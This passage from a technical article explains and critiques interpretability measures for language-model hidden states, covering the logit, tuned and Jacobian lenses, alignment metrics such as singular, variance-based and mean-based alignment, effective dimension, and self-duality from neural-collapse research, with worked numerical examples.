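$$\text{OA}_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[y_i = \arg\max_v\; w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{i,\ell})\big],$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Their formula for accuracy also has a second version, which divides each logit by the sum of all the logits. That version fails when the sum is negative, because the division then reverses the order of the tokens.

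At the last layer, output alignment equals the model's accuracy. The proof of Theorem 1 also works at every other layer, since it only compares states with rows of $W$. Output alignment at a layer therefore can't exceed the maximum separability of the normalised states at that layer. The shortfall again splits into a part due to the label-difference direction and a part due to non-label tokens.

### Five scores from the same logits

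Accuracy can be measured over the full vocabulary or over the candidate labels alone. In the label-restricted case, an answer is correct if the true label has a higher logit than every other candidate label, even if a token outside the label set scores higher. Other measures of the readout are the true label's rank in the vocabulary, its softmax probability, and its logit margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit among the competing labels.

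The table shows invented logits for three reviews in a vocabulary of four tokens. The true label is "positive" each time.

| Review | "positive" | "negative" | line break | "the" | Full vocabulary | Label-restricted | Rank | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | correct | correct | 1 | 0.83 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | wrong | correct | 3 | 0.03 | 2 |
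| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | wrong | wrong | 2 | 0.26 | −1 |

The right label outscores the wrong one by the same margin for review B as for review A, but B fails the full-vocabulary test because a line break and "the" outscore both labels. The right label ranks higher and has a higher probability for C than for B, although in C the wrong label outscores it.

With two labels, the margin for a positive review is $(w_+ - w_-) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$. Of these scores, only the margin measures how far the state lies along the label-difference direction. Label-restricted accuracy uses only the margin's sign. Full-vocabulary accuracy, rank and probability also depend on the unembedding vectors of tokens unrelated to the task.

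Full-vocabulary accuracy combines two abilities, producing a label word at all and choosing the right one:

$$\text{OA} = \Pr(\text{top token is a label}) \times \Pr(\text{right label} \mid \text{top token is a label}).$$

Two layers can have the same output alignment but different label-restricted accuracy. If both are tested on 100 reviews, half of them positive, and the top token at the first layer is always "positive", that layer's output alignment is 100 per cent times 50 per cent, or 50 per cent. If a label comes first on 60 reviews at the second layer and is right on 50 of them, its output alignment is also 50 per cent. Label-restricted accuracy is 50 per cent at the first layer, which hasn't distinguished the reviews at all. At the second it could be as high as 90 per cent, if the right label beats the wrong one on all 40 reviews where some other token came first.

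Yang and colleagues use "output alignment" for both this accuracy and a condition in their theorem, which requires one of the two labels to score higher than every other token. The layer that always predicts "positive" meets this condition on every review, but its accuracy is 50 per cent.

Random guessing between two labels gives a label-restricted accuracy of 50 per cent but a full-vocabulary accuracy near zero when the guess can be any token. A rise in full-vocabulary accuracy from 0 to 50 per cent across the layers may therefore only mean that the hidden states have come to favour label words over other words. Prompts without worked examples may not indicate that a label should follow, which is one possible reason for near-zero full-vocabulary accuracy on them. If the correct label is "positive", the separate token "Positive" also counts as a wrong answer when it ranks first.

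A label-restricted readout always returns one of the two labels, even if both rank thousands of places down the full vocabulary and the model would almost never produce either. If one class is more common, always guessing that class scores above 50 per cent, so 50 per cent is the right baseline only when the classes are balanced. Reporting both full-vocabulary and label-restricted accuracy avoids most of the confusion, and it doesn't require running the model again because both are computed from the same logits.

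The effect of scoring against the full vocabulary depends on the task. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, used the logit lens on small transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations between entities. In one model, the top token at the answer position was the correct intermediate entity at every step, even on chains longer than any in training. For another model they reported probabilities, which peaked at about 0.95 to 1.00 for steps within the training range and 0.90 to 0.92 for two steps beyond it. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the maximum over all repetitions of the layers. Models trained only on such a task also have no line breaks or articles to compete with the answer, so full-vocabulary scoring lowers their scores much less than it lowers those of a general language model.

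Some studies compare the readout with the model's final prediction instead of the true label. Nostalgebraist tracked the rank of GPT-2's eventual top token across the layers. In one prompt that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. This kind of score measures how early the model reaches its answer, so it can be perfect even when the answer is wrong and output alignment is zero.

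### Bias, drift and models on which the lens fails

The logit lens is systematically biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging its predicted probabilities over many positions and comparing the result with the same average for the model's final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

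Bias, like a missing intercept, can hide a good separation between the classes. If it adds the same large constant to every logit difference ("positive" minus "negative"), the readout is always "positive" and label-restricted accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The AUROC of the logit difference doesn't change, so it is useful to report it alongside accuracy.

The other main problem is that a concept's direction may change from layer to layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens assumes a concept at a middle layer already lies along its output direction. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance matrices of hidden states at two layers are less similar the further apart the layers are, even after removing the high-variance "rogue" dimensions. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer.

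In the earlier example, the label-difference direction points east, but the positive states lie to the north and the negative states to the south. If these are the states at layer 10, the logit lens gives chance accuracy there. The model can still classify every review correctly if its later layers rotate the plane a quarter turn clockwise, which moves the positive states to the east. Low output alignment in a middle layer can therefore mean either that the answer is missing or that it lies in another direction, and a probe on the same states can help distinguish the two.

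The lens hardly works on some models. On the passage that Belrose and colleagues display, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Nostalgebraist tried to make the method work for GPT-Neo by keeping the last transformer layer and skipping only the ones before it, which partly helped. Because failures vary by model family, two models can differ in middle-layer output alignment without differing in how well they handle the task.

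### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct both faults. It passes the hidden state through a learned affine map before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the updates that the logit lens sets to zero. Those updates may be far from zero on average, and the output layer may depend on that average. The matrix $A_\ell$ changes the basis, so it can turn north into east in the example above. Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, a pair that Belrose and colleagues call a translator, while the unembedding matrix stays fixed.

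Training started each translator as the identity map and minimised the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. It took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 66 million in all, and used no task labels. The evaluation used a separate 16.4 million tokens and models of up to 20 billion parameters.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity throughout. Perplexity measures how poorly a distribution predicts the next token. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a small loss. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (Spearman correlation −0.78), which fits the idea that translators correct for drift. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On one of two test sets, they did about as well as translators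 trained on Vicuna. On the other, their divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher.

Even if a lens predicts the model's output well, it may rely on different directions in the hidden state than the model does. Belrose and colleagues tested this by finding the directions that most influenced the tuned lens's output and removing them from the model's own hidden states. These directions also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output. This supports the tuned lens as a description of the model, although a direction can influence both outputs in different ways.

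Training a dense translator for every layer takes a lot of compute, since each has $d^2 + d$ parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) restricts $A_\ell$ to the identity plus a matrix of low rank $r$, which reduces this to $2dr + d$. In GPT-2 Small, translators of rank 64 had about a sixth as many parameters as dense ones. The KL divergence from the model's output, averaged over the 12 layers, was 0.600 for the rank-64 translators and 0.543 for the dense ones.

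In the same experiment, the low-rank lens at rank 384 had as many weights as the dense one and nearly the same divergence, 0.539, but the two lenses chose the same top token only 79 per cent of the time on average. Two learned readouts can thus match the model about equally well and still disagree on the top token for about a fifth of the states. An accuracy measured with a tuned lens therefore depends partly on the details of its training, whereas the logit lens always gives the same accuracy for the same model and prompts.

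### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the correction from the model's derivatives instead of training a map to match its predictions. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final hidden state changes when one nudges each coordinate of the state at layer $\ell$. The Jacobian lens averages these tables,

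$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $L$ is the last layer, and applies the average to the state before the usual readout:

$$z = W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The average runs over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, all positions $t$ in each passage, and all positions $t' \geq t$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

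Apart from the normalisation gains, the Jacobian lens compares two labels by projecting the hidden state onto $J_\ell^\top (w_+ - w_-)$. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) calls such a direction the pullback of an unembedding vector. In the quarter-turn example, $J_\ell$ rotates north to east, so its transpose rotates the label-difference direction from east back to north, where the positive states are. The lens therefore classifies the layer-10 states correctly.

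Gurnee and colleagues compared the pulled-back vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the original unembedding vectors, which the logit lens uses. In the first third of the model, the two were nearly at right angles. Their average cosine climbed to around 0.7 by 58 per cent of the model's depth and approached 1 in the last few layers. The early result is hard to interpret because the Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly noise there. From the middle onwards, a token's effective direction appears to turn gradually towards its unembedding vector.

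The main tests used prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers but gave meaningless fragments in the first 58 per cent of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent onwards and never had "Mars" as its top token.

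Gurnee and colleagues scored each lens on six sets of such prompts by how often the intermediate word appeared among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, for a range of $k$. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, though it only narrowly beat the logit lens on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On prompts that need several steps of reasoning, removing the intermediate word's direction changed the model's output about twice as much when the direction came from the Jacobian lens as when it came from either of the other lenses.

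The ranking reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the model, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poor next-token prediction a strength, since they want to see intermediate steps. But output alignment concerns the next token, so the Jacobian lens may well give lower accuracies than the logit lens in a classification task. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a variant that counts only a state's effect at its own position, which would suit the last token of a classification prompt better.

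Researchers disagree about what an average Jacobian estimates. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if the hidden states have a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

where $f$ maps a hidden state to the average of the final states at the same and later positions. The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit to $f$. On this view, the Jacobian lens is an approximate regression, even though nobody has fitted one.

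Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The identity can then fail even in one dimension. For example, if $f(h) = h^3$ and $h$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1, but the best-fitting line has slope 0.6. Yan and colleagues also derive this bias, and they measure it shrinking towards the output in Qwen3-8B. The regression view is therefore safest in late layers, where the logit lens also needs the least correction.

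Ostrow and colleagues argue that averaging favours directions along which a nudge has a large effect on the final state, and one that is similar at successive later positions and across different texts. This could be a drawback for classification from examples, because an average over general text will largely miss any change the demonstrations make to how the later layers treat the state at the final colon. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that the directions the Jacobian lens picks out can account for almost any share of the variance in the hidden states.

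According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the method gives only single tokens, as the older lenses do, and is most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers.

### When a lens becomes a probe

A lens that learns more can find the answer in more places, but its accuracy then says less about alignment with the model's own output vectors. The algebra shows how far this can go. With an affine map $A h + b$ in front of the unembedding matrix, the choice between two labels depends on the direction $A^\top (w_+ - w_-)$. For any direction $q$, setting $A = u q^\top$ gives

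$$(w_+ - w_-) \cdot A h = \lVert w_+ - w_- \rVert\,(q \cdot h),$$

which has the same sign as $q \cdot h$. If someone trained $A$ and $b$ on the true labels, the result would be an ordinary linear probe, and the unembedding matrix would no longer constrain it.

Its training target keeps the tuned lens from becoming such a probe. The translators are trained to reproduce the model's whole output distribution on general text, so they can't specialise in film reviews. This matters more than the number of parameters. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, a dense translator has about 16.8 million parameters and a two-label probe has 4,097, but only the probe is fitted to the task.

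The translators can still do some of the later layers' computation. If a middle-layer state contains information from which the model will later compute "positive", a translator can learn to predict the word directly from that information. Gurnee and colleagues explain the missing intermediate steps this way. A translator's accuracy, like a probe's, shows that the answer is predictable from the state, but not whether the model has computed it yet.

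Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. A constant can't carry information about the review, but it can make label words more likely in general. That would raise full-vocabulary accuracy without making the lens any better at telling positive reviews from negative ones. On balanced data, this would show up as label-restricted accuracy that stays near 50 per cent.

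The Jacobian lens uses as many numbers per layer as the tuned lens's matrix, but they come from the model's own derivatives. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the average Jacobian is specific to a model checkpoint and independent of the downstream task, so the lens can't adapt to a set of labels as a probe can. However, its directions are unembedding directions pulled back through the average Jacobian, so high accuracy shows that the later layers would on average carry the states towards the right label. The states themselves may still be at right angles to $u$. One could also leave the states unchanged and use the unembedding matrix from another training checkpoint, which changes the output vectors.

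The logit lens is the most direct measure of how a layer's hidden states align with the model's own unembedding vectors, and the other readouts help explain its failures. Suppose that on balanced data a middle layer has a label-restricted accuracy of 52 per cent with the logit lens, 85 per cent with the tuned lens and 88 per cent with a probe. The states then contain most of the information needed to choose the label, and the tuned lens can use it even though it was trained on general text, but projecting the states onto the label-difference direction and thresholding at zero doesn't recover it. If the AUROC of the logit difference is also near one half, an offset can't explain the failure, and the direction itself must be wrong.

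## Singular-vector, variance and mean measures

Logit-lens accuracy can show that the label-difference direction $u$ fails to separate a layer's hidden states, but it shows little about how the states are arranged around $u$. Yang and colleagues describe this arrangement with four measures of directional alignment, plus effective dimension, which doesn't involve $u$. Many directions separate samples like theirs perfectly, so there is no single best direction to compare with $u$. The four measures instead use the hidden states' widest axes, variance and class means.

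An example from the first section can illustrate all of these measures. In it, $u$ points east, and two classes of equal size are centred one unit east and one unit west of the origin. Within each class, the standard deviation is 0.3 from east to west and 5 from north to south.

### Singular alignment

Singular alignment compares $u$ with the directions in which the cloud spreads most. Centre the hidden states, find the two right singular vectors with the largest singular values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and take the larger absolute cosine:

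$$\text{SA} = \max\big(|v_1 \cdot u|,\ |v_2 \cdot u|\big).$$

The measure is 1 if $u$ lies along one of the two widest axes and 0 if $u$ is at right angles to both. Yang and colleagues define it for the top $r$ vectors and use $r = 2$ in practice.

They treat the top singular vectors as approximations to the best separating direction. This works if the classes differ more than their members do. Suppose the two classes are equally large, their means differ by the vector $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, and the variance within each class is $s^2$ in every direction. The covariance matrix of the whole cloud is then

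$$s^2 I + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

The variance is $s^2 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2/4$ along $\delta$ and $s^2$ in every direction perpendicular to it, so $v_1$ points along $\delta$. Within a class, real hidden states vary by different amounts in different directions. In the example, the variance is 25 from north to south and 1.09 from east to west, so $v_1$ points north and is unrelated to the label.

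Singular alignment is still 1 in the example, because $v_2$ points east. But a plane has only two singular vectors, and any direction in it has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a label direction that matched the third singular vector exactly would score 0, even if the third singular value were only slightly smaller than the second. If the second and third singular vectors swapped order at the next layer, singular alignment would jump from 0 to 1 with almost no change in the hidden states.

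When the two largest singular values are equal, their singular vectors can be any two perpendicular directions in a plane. A label direction $u$ in that plane can then score anything from 0.71 to 1, depending on which pair the software returns. The length of $u$'s projection onto the plane, $\sqrt{(v_1 \cdot u)^2 + (v_2 \cdot u)^2}$, is 1 for every such pair, so it would be a more stable measure.

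Cosines between unrelated directions are close to zero in high dimensions. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, a random direction has an average singular alignment of about 0.025, so even 0.2 would be well above chance. But unembedding differences aren't random directions, and they may align with the directions in which the hidden states spread most, whatever the task. A stricter baseline would be the same measure for pairs of words unrelated to the task, such as "table" and "seven".

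### Variance-based alignment

Variance-based alignment is the share of the cloud's total variance that lies along $u$. Using the centred states $\bar H$ and their singular values $\sigma_i$, one can write it in two ways:

$$\text{VA} = \frac{\lVert \bar H u \rVert^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,(v_i \cdot u)^2.$$

The first form divides the sum of the squared projections onto $u$ by the sum of the squared lengths of the centred states. The second multiplies each singular vector's share of the variance by its squared cosine with $u$, then sums the products. Variance-based alignment therefore depends on every singular vector, weighted by its share of the variance, while singular alignment uses only two singular vectors and doesn't weight them by variance. Variance-based alignment can't exceed the largest share, which it reaches when $u$ lies along $v_1$.

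In the example, the share is 1.09 divided by 26.09, or 4.2 per cent. The average share over all directions in a $d$-dimensional space is $1/d$. For Gemma-2B this is about 0.05 per cent, so a share of 4.2 per cent in that model would be more than 80 times the average.

The formula that Yang and colleagues print differs from this one. Their main text calls the measure a proportion of the total variance, and their appendix calls it a ratio and specifies variance about the mean. But the formula in the appendix is

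$$u^\top \frac{H^\top H}{n}\, u,$$

which has no division by the total variance and uses the original states $H$ instead of the centred ones. Writing $\bar h$ for the overall mean, the printed expression equals

$$\text{variance along } u + (u \cdot \bar h)^2.$$

In the example the overall mean is at the origin, so the printed formula gives 1.09. Moving the cloud ten units east raises this to 101.09, although the cloud's shape hasn't changed. Doubling every hidden state multiplies the result by four. If hidden states grow longer from one layer to the next, the result will therefore rise even when the share of variance along $u$ stays the same. This matters because the measure is mainly used to compare layers.

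Both verbal descriptions fit the centred proportion, so the formula probably leaves out two steps. The preprint that contains it does not link to code that would show which version produced the published curves. From here on, variance-based alignment means the centred proportion.

### Mean-based alignment

Mean-based alignment is the distance between the class means along $u$, measured in within-class standard deviations:

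$$D = \frac{u \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n_+ s_+^2 + n_- s_-^2}{n_+ + n_-}}}.$$

Here $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances of the two classes along $u$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of states in them. $D$ is almost the same as Cohen's $d$, which statisticians use to measure effect size. In the example, the means are 2 units apart and the standard deviation is 0.3, so $D$ is about 6.7.

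If both classes are normally distributed along $u$ with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the means classifies a share $\Phi(D/2)$ of the states correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 69 per cent for $D = 1$ and 84 per cent for $D = 2$. Like the accuracy of a probe with an intercept, $D$ doesn't depend on where the classes lie relative to the output layer's threshold of zero, so a high $D$ doesn't guarantee a high label-restricted accuracy. $D$ also doesn't measure anything about tokens other than the two labels.

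One can separate the angle from the other ingredients of $D$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and the vector from one class mean to the other, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation in the denominator, then

$$D = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert \cos\theta}{s}.$$

$D$ can therefore rise because the class means move further apart, because the line between them turns towards $u$, or because each class becomes less spread out along $u$. Only the second is a change of direction, so a study of whether demonstrations rotate the hidden states towards the label direction should also report $\cos\theta$.

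The paper's main text and appendix again differ. Yang and colleagues divide the gap by the pooled variance in the text, but by the square root of that variance in the appendix. The choice can reverse a comparison between layers. Suppose the gap is 6 and the standard deviation is 2 at one layer, and the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 1 at another. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 3 and 2, while dividing by the variance gives 1.5 and 2. Doubling every hidden state also halves the result when dividing by the variance. The appendix gives the calculation step by step, so it more likely describes what the researchers computed.

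### Which measures use the true labels

All four directional measures depend on the label words, since those determine $u$. Only mean-based alignment and composite alignment (the product of variance-based and mean-based alignment) also depend on which reviews are positive. The table shows the measures for the example with its true labels, with the labels shuffled among the reviews, and with every label flipped.

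| Measure | True labels | Shuffled labels | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance-based alignment | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Mean-based alignment | 6.7 | about 0 | −6.7 |
| Composite alignment | 0.28 | about 0 | −0.28 |
| Effective dimension | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With the opposite labels, the output layer would get almost every review wrong. Singular and variance-based alignment would be the same as with the original labels, because the first takes an absolute value and the second a square. They also don't show whether the variation along $u$ comes from the sentiment of the reviews or from something unrelated. For example, a model might lean towards "positive" on long reviews and "negative" on short ones. The states would then spread out along $u$, and both measures would rise, even if length were unrelated to sentiment.

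True labels play a small part in the other measures when a dataset has more than two classes, because Yang and colleagues average each measure over pairs of labels. Shuffling the labels would change which states go into each pair's calculation.

Averaging over pairs also hides information. Mean-based alignment is negative for a pair whose classes lie on the wrong sides of each other, and this can cancel a positive value from another pair. For composite alignment, the average of the products generally differs from the product of the averages, so one can't recover the composite curve from the other two curves. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies attention heads using a single subspace for the task instead of separate pairs.

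### How the class gap contributes to the variance

Mean-based and variance-based alignment partly measure the same thing, because a gap between the class means adds to the variance along $u$. For two classes of equal size, the total variance along $u$ equals the average within-class variance plus a quarter of the squared gap between the class means.

Let $g$ be the gap between the class means along $u$ and $s^2$ the average of the two within-class variances. The overall mean lies halfway between the class means, at a distance of $g/2$ from each. A positive state's distance from the overall mean is therefore its deviation from its own class mean plus $g/2$. When one squares this and averages over the positive states, the cross term disappears because the deviations average to zero, which leaves $s_+^2 + g^2/4$. The negative states give $s_-^2 + g^2/4$ in the same way. Averaging over both classes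 and substituting $g = Ds$ gives

$$\text{variance along } u = s^2 + \frac{g^2}{4} = s^2\left(1 + \frac{D^2}{4}\right).$$

In the example, $s^2$ is 0.09 and $D^2/4$ is about 11.1, so the variance $s^2(1 + D^2/4)$ is 1.09, as found earlier. If a fraction $p$ of the states belong to one class, $p(1-p)$ replaces the $\tfrac14$. With nine positive reviews for every negative one, $p(1-p)$ is 0.09, so the same $D$ adds about a third as much variance as in a balanced dataset.

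The identity also implies that the difference between the classes accounts for a fraction $D^2/(4 + D^2)$ of the variance along $u$. The table below shows this fraction for several values of $D$. The composite column gives composite alignment divided by $s^2/T$, the share of the cloud's total variance $T$ that is within-class variance along $u$. The accuracy column assumes bell-shaped classes with the same spread and a threshold halfway between their means.

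| $D$ | Variance along $u$, as a multiple of $s^2$ | Part due to the class gap | Composite, as a multiple of $s^2/T$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 6% | 0.53 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 20% | 1.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 84% |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 20 | 98% |

At $D = 1$, four fifths of the variance along $u$ is unrelated to the difference between the class means, but variance-based alignment still counts it. This measure mostly reflects label variation only when $D$ exceeds 2, and checking whether $D$ is that large requires the true labels.

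### What composite alignment rewards

Yang and colleagues multiply the two measures to capture both the size of the separation along $u$ and its importance relative to the cloud's other variation. They regard the product as a robust proxy for directional alignment. Substituting the identity gives, for two equal classes,

$$\text{CA} = \text{VA} \times D = \frac{s^2}{T}\left(D + \frac{D^3}{4}\right).$$

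If the within-class share $s^2/T$ stays fixed, composite alignment grows roughly in proportion to $D$ when $D$ is small and to $D^3$ when $D$ is large. From $D = 2$ to $D = 4$, it increases fivefold, while accuracy rises by only 14 points under the assumptions of the table. A steep rise in composite alignment may therefore correspond to a modest improvement in classification. The datasets with the largest $D$ will also tend to dominate an average over several datasets.

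The formula looks different if the gap stays fixed and the spread within the classes changes. Replacing $D$ with $g/s$ gives

$$\text{CA} = \frac{g}{T}\left(s + \frac{g^2}{4s}\right).$$

For a given gap and total variance, this is smallest at $s = g/2$, where $D = 2$. Below that spread, tightening the classes raises composite alignment, as one would want. Above it, the opposite happens, and blurring the classes further raises composite alignment because the extra within-class variance counts towards the variance along $u$. With a gap of 1, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 halves $D$ but raises composite alignment by 70 per cent. (Extra spread along $u$ also adds to the total variance, but this hardly matters when $u$ accounts for a small share of it.)

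A simple correction is to count only the variance that comes from the class gap:

$$\text{VA} \times \frac{D^2}{4 + D^2} = \frac{g^2}{4T}.$$

This share can't increase just because the classes become noisier. Reporting it with $D$ would give one number for the relative size of the separation and another for the overlap between the classes.

The shared ingredients also affect how much weight to give measures that rise at the same layer. If $D$ increases while $s^2/T$ stays constant, the variance-based and composite measures must increase too, so the three rising curves would amount to one finding. Variance-based alignment adds information when the classes tighten, because $D$ then rises while the variance along $u$ falls. If both rose together, the gap would have grown relative to the rest of the cloud.

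### Effective dimension

Effective dimension estimates how many directions carry a substantial part of the variance. Yang and colleagues compute it from the singular values of the centred states:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Other fields call this quantity the participation ratio. If $k$ directions share the variance equally, each $p_i$ is $1/k$ and the effective dimension is $k$. If one direction has all the variance, the effective dimension is 1. Because each $p_i$ is squared, the directions with the most variance have the most influence. A single direction with 90 per cent of the variance keeps the effective dimension below 1.24, no matter how many others share the remaining 10 per cent. The high-variance "rogue dimensions" that Belrose and colleagues describe can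 therefore largely determine the result.

Yang and colleagues use effective dimension as an indirect sign of separability and alignment. They suggest that a low value may mean the hidden states concentrate along the label directions. That interpretation needs separate evidence, because the formula contains neither $u$ nor the true labels. In the example, the effective dimension is only 1.09, but the dominant direction runs north to south, at right angles to $u$.

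A widening gap between the classes can also raise or lower the effective dimension. In the example, moving the two clusters apart until the east–west variance reaches 25 raises the effective dimension from 1.09 to 2, because the cloud then spreads equally in both directions. Moving them further apart lowers it towards 1. Yang and colleagues find that with demonstrations in the prompt, effective dimension first rises through the layers and then falls as alignment starts to improve. The fall fits their account that the states gather along the label directions. A widening gap between the classes could also have contributed to the rise, but checking this would require the variance along $u$ at each layer.

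The effective dimension also depends on the number of hidden states. Centring $n$ states leaves at most $n - 1$ directions with any variance, so the effective dimension for a pair of professions in the famous-people dataset, with 30 names, can't exceed 29. The estimate is still too low with larger samples. If 1,000 states come from a distribution with equal variance in every direction of a 2,048-dimensional space, their effective dimension will be about 670. This mostly isn't a problem when comparing layers or prompts on the same queries, but it is when comparing datasets of different sizes.

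### Self-duality

Research on neural collapse offers another way to compare class means with output vectors. Researchers first observed this pattern in image classifiers that were trained long after they stopped making errors on the training data. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties. The final-layer states of each class move closer to their class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. Each class's output vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, which is called self-duality. As a result, the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

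For class $c$, Wu and Papyan measure self-duality as the cosine

$$\frac{w_c \cdot (\mu_c - \bar\mu)}{\lVert w_c \rVert\,\lVert \mu_c - \bar\mu \rVert},$$

which approaches 1 for every class under neural collapse. In a language model, every token in the vocabulary is a class, and $\mu_c$ is the average final hidden state over all the contexts in which token $c$ comes next. The vector $\bar\mu$ is the unweighted average of these class means. The class mean for "positive" thus covers every kind of text in which the word appears, whereas Yang and colleagues average over reviews whose correct label is "positive".

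One can also compare all the classes at once, as *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) does by stacking the centred class means into a matrix $M$ with the same shape as the matrix of output vectors $W$. Earlier work measured self-duality as a distance, usually in the form

$$\left\lVert \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M \rVert_F} \right\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is 0 when the two matrices are proportional. This is stricter than the cosines, because it also requires the output vectors to have the same relative lengths as the class means.

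With only two classes, self-duality implies perfect agreement between $u$ and the class gap. The centred means are $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$, so if $w_+$ points along the first and $w_-$ along the second, their difference points along $\delta$. But perfect agreement doesn't imply self-duality. If $\delta = (2, 0)$, $w_+ = (1, 2)$ and $w_- = (-1, 2)$, then $u$ points along $\delta$, but the cosine between $w_+$ and $\delta$ is only 0.45. Self-duality uses single unembedding vectors, so it depends on the component that all of them share, which has no effect on the model's probabilities. Subtracting the average row of $W$ first would remove this dependence.

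Self-duality, at least in its cosine form, also doesn't depend on the spread within classes, so two models with the same cosines can have very different overlap between classes. Self-duality is closest to the factor $\cos\theta$ in mean-based alignment.

Language models violate the conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse. Those conditions are that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of hidden dimensions, every class is equally common, similar hidden states have the same label, and training continues past zero error. A language model's classes are its tokens, which far outnumber its dimensions, and some are much more common than others. The same context can also precede different tokens. Over half the sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma.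 The hidden state for such a context belongs to several classes, so training can't place it at the mean of each class unless those means are equal.

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, whose vocabulary has 29,233 tokens. They varied width, depth, training time and weight decay. None of the models reached self-duality. The average cosine between unembedding vectors and class means was only weakly related to width and almost unrelated to validation loss, the prediction error on text held out from training.

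The variation in the cosines across tokens, relative to their average, did fall in wider and longer-trained models, and it was lower in models with lower validation loss. Wu and Papyan call this "uniform duality". It measures how evenly the tokens align with their class means rather than how closely, so a model in which every token had a cosine of 0.1 would have perfect uniform duality.

The pattern reversed when Wu and Papyan held the model's size fixed. They compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Self-duality accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in validation loss ($p = 0.006$), while uniform duality accounted for almost none ($p = 0.98$). Wu and Papyan suggest that model capacity may confound uniform duality, while self-duality is a subtler indicator of how well a model generalises. The result is only suggestive, because it comes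 from one small architecture trained for a single pass through the data, and self-duality was one of seven properties they tested.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers a possible reason why language models fall short of self-duality. It analyses a simplified model of training that optimises hidden states and output vectors directly, with no network to constrain them. There, up to rotation and scaling, both sets of vectors are determined by the singular vectors of a matrix that records which words follow which contexts.

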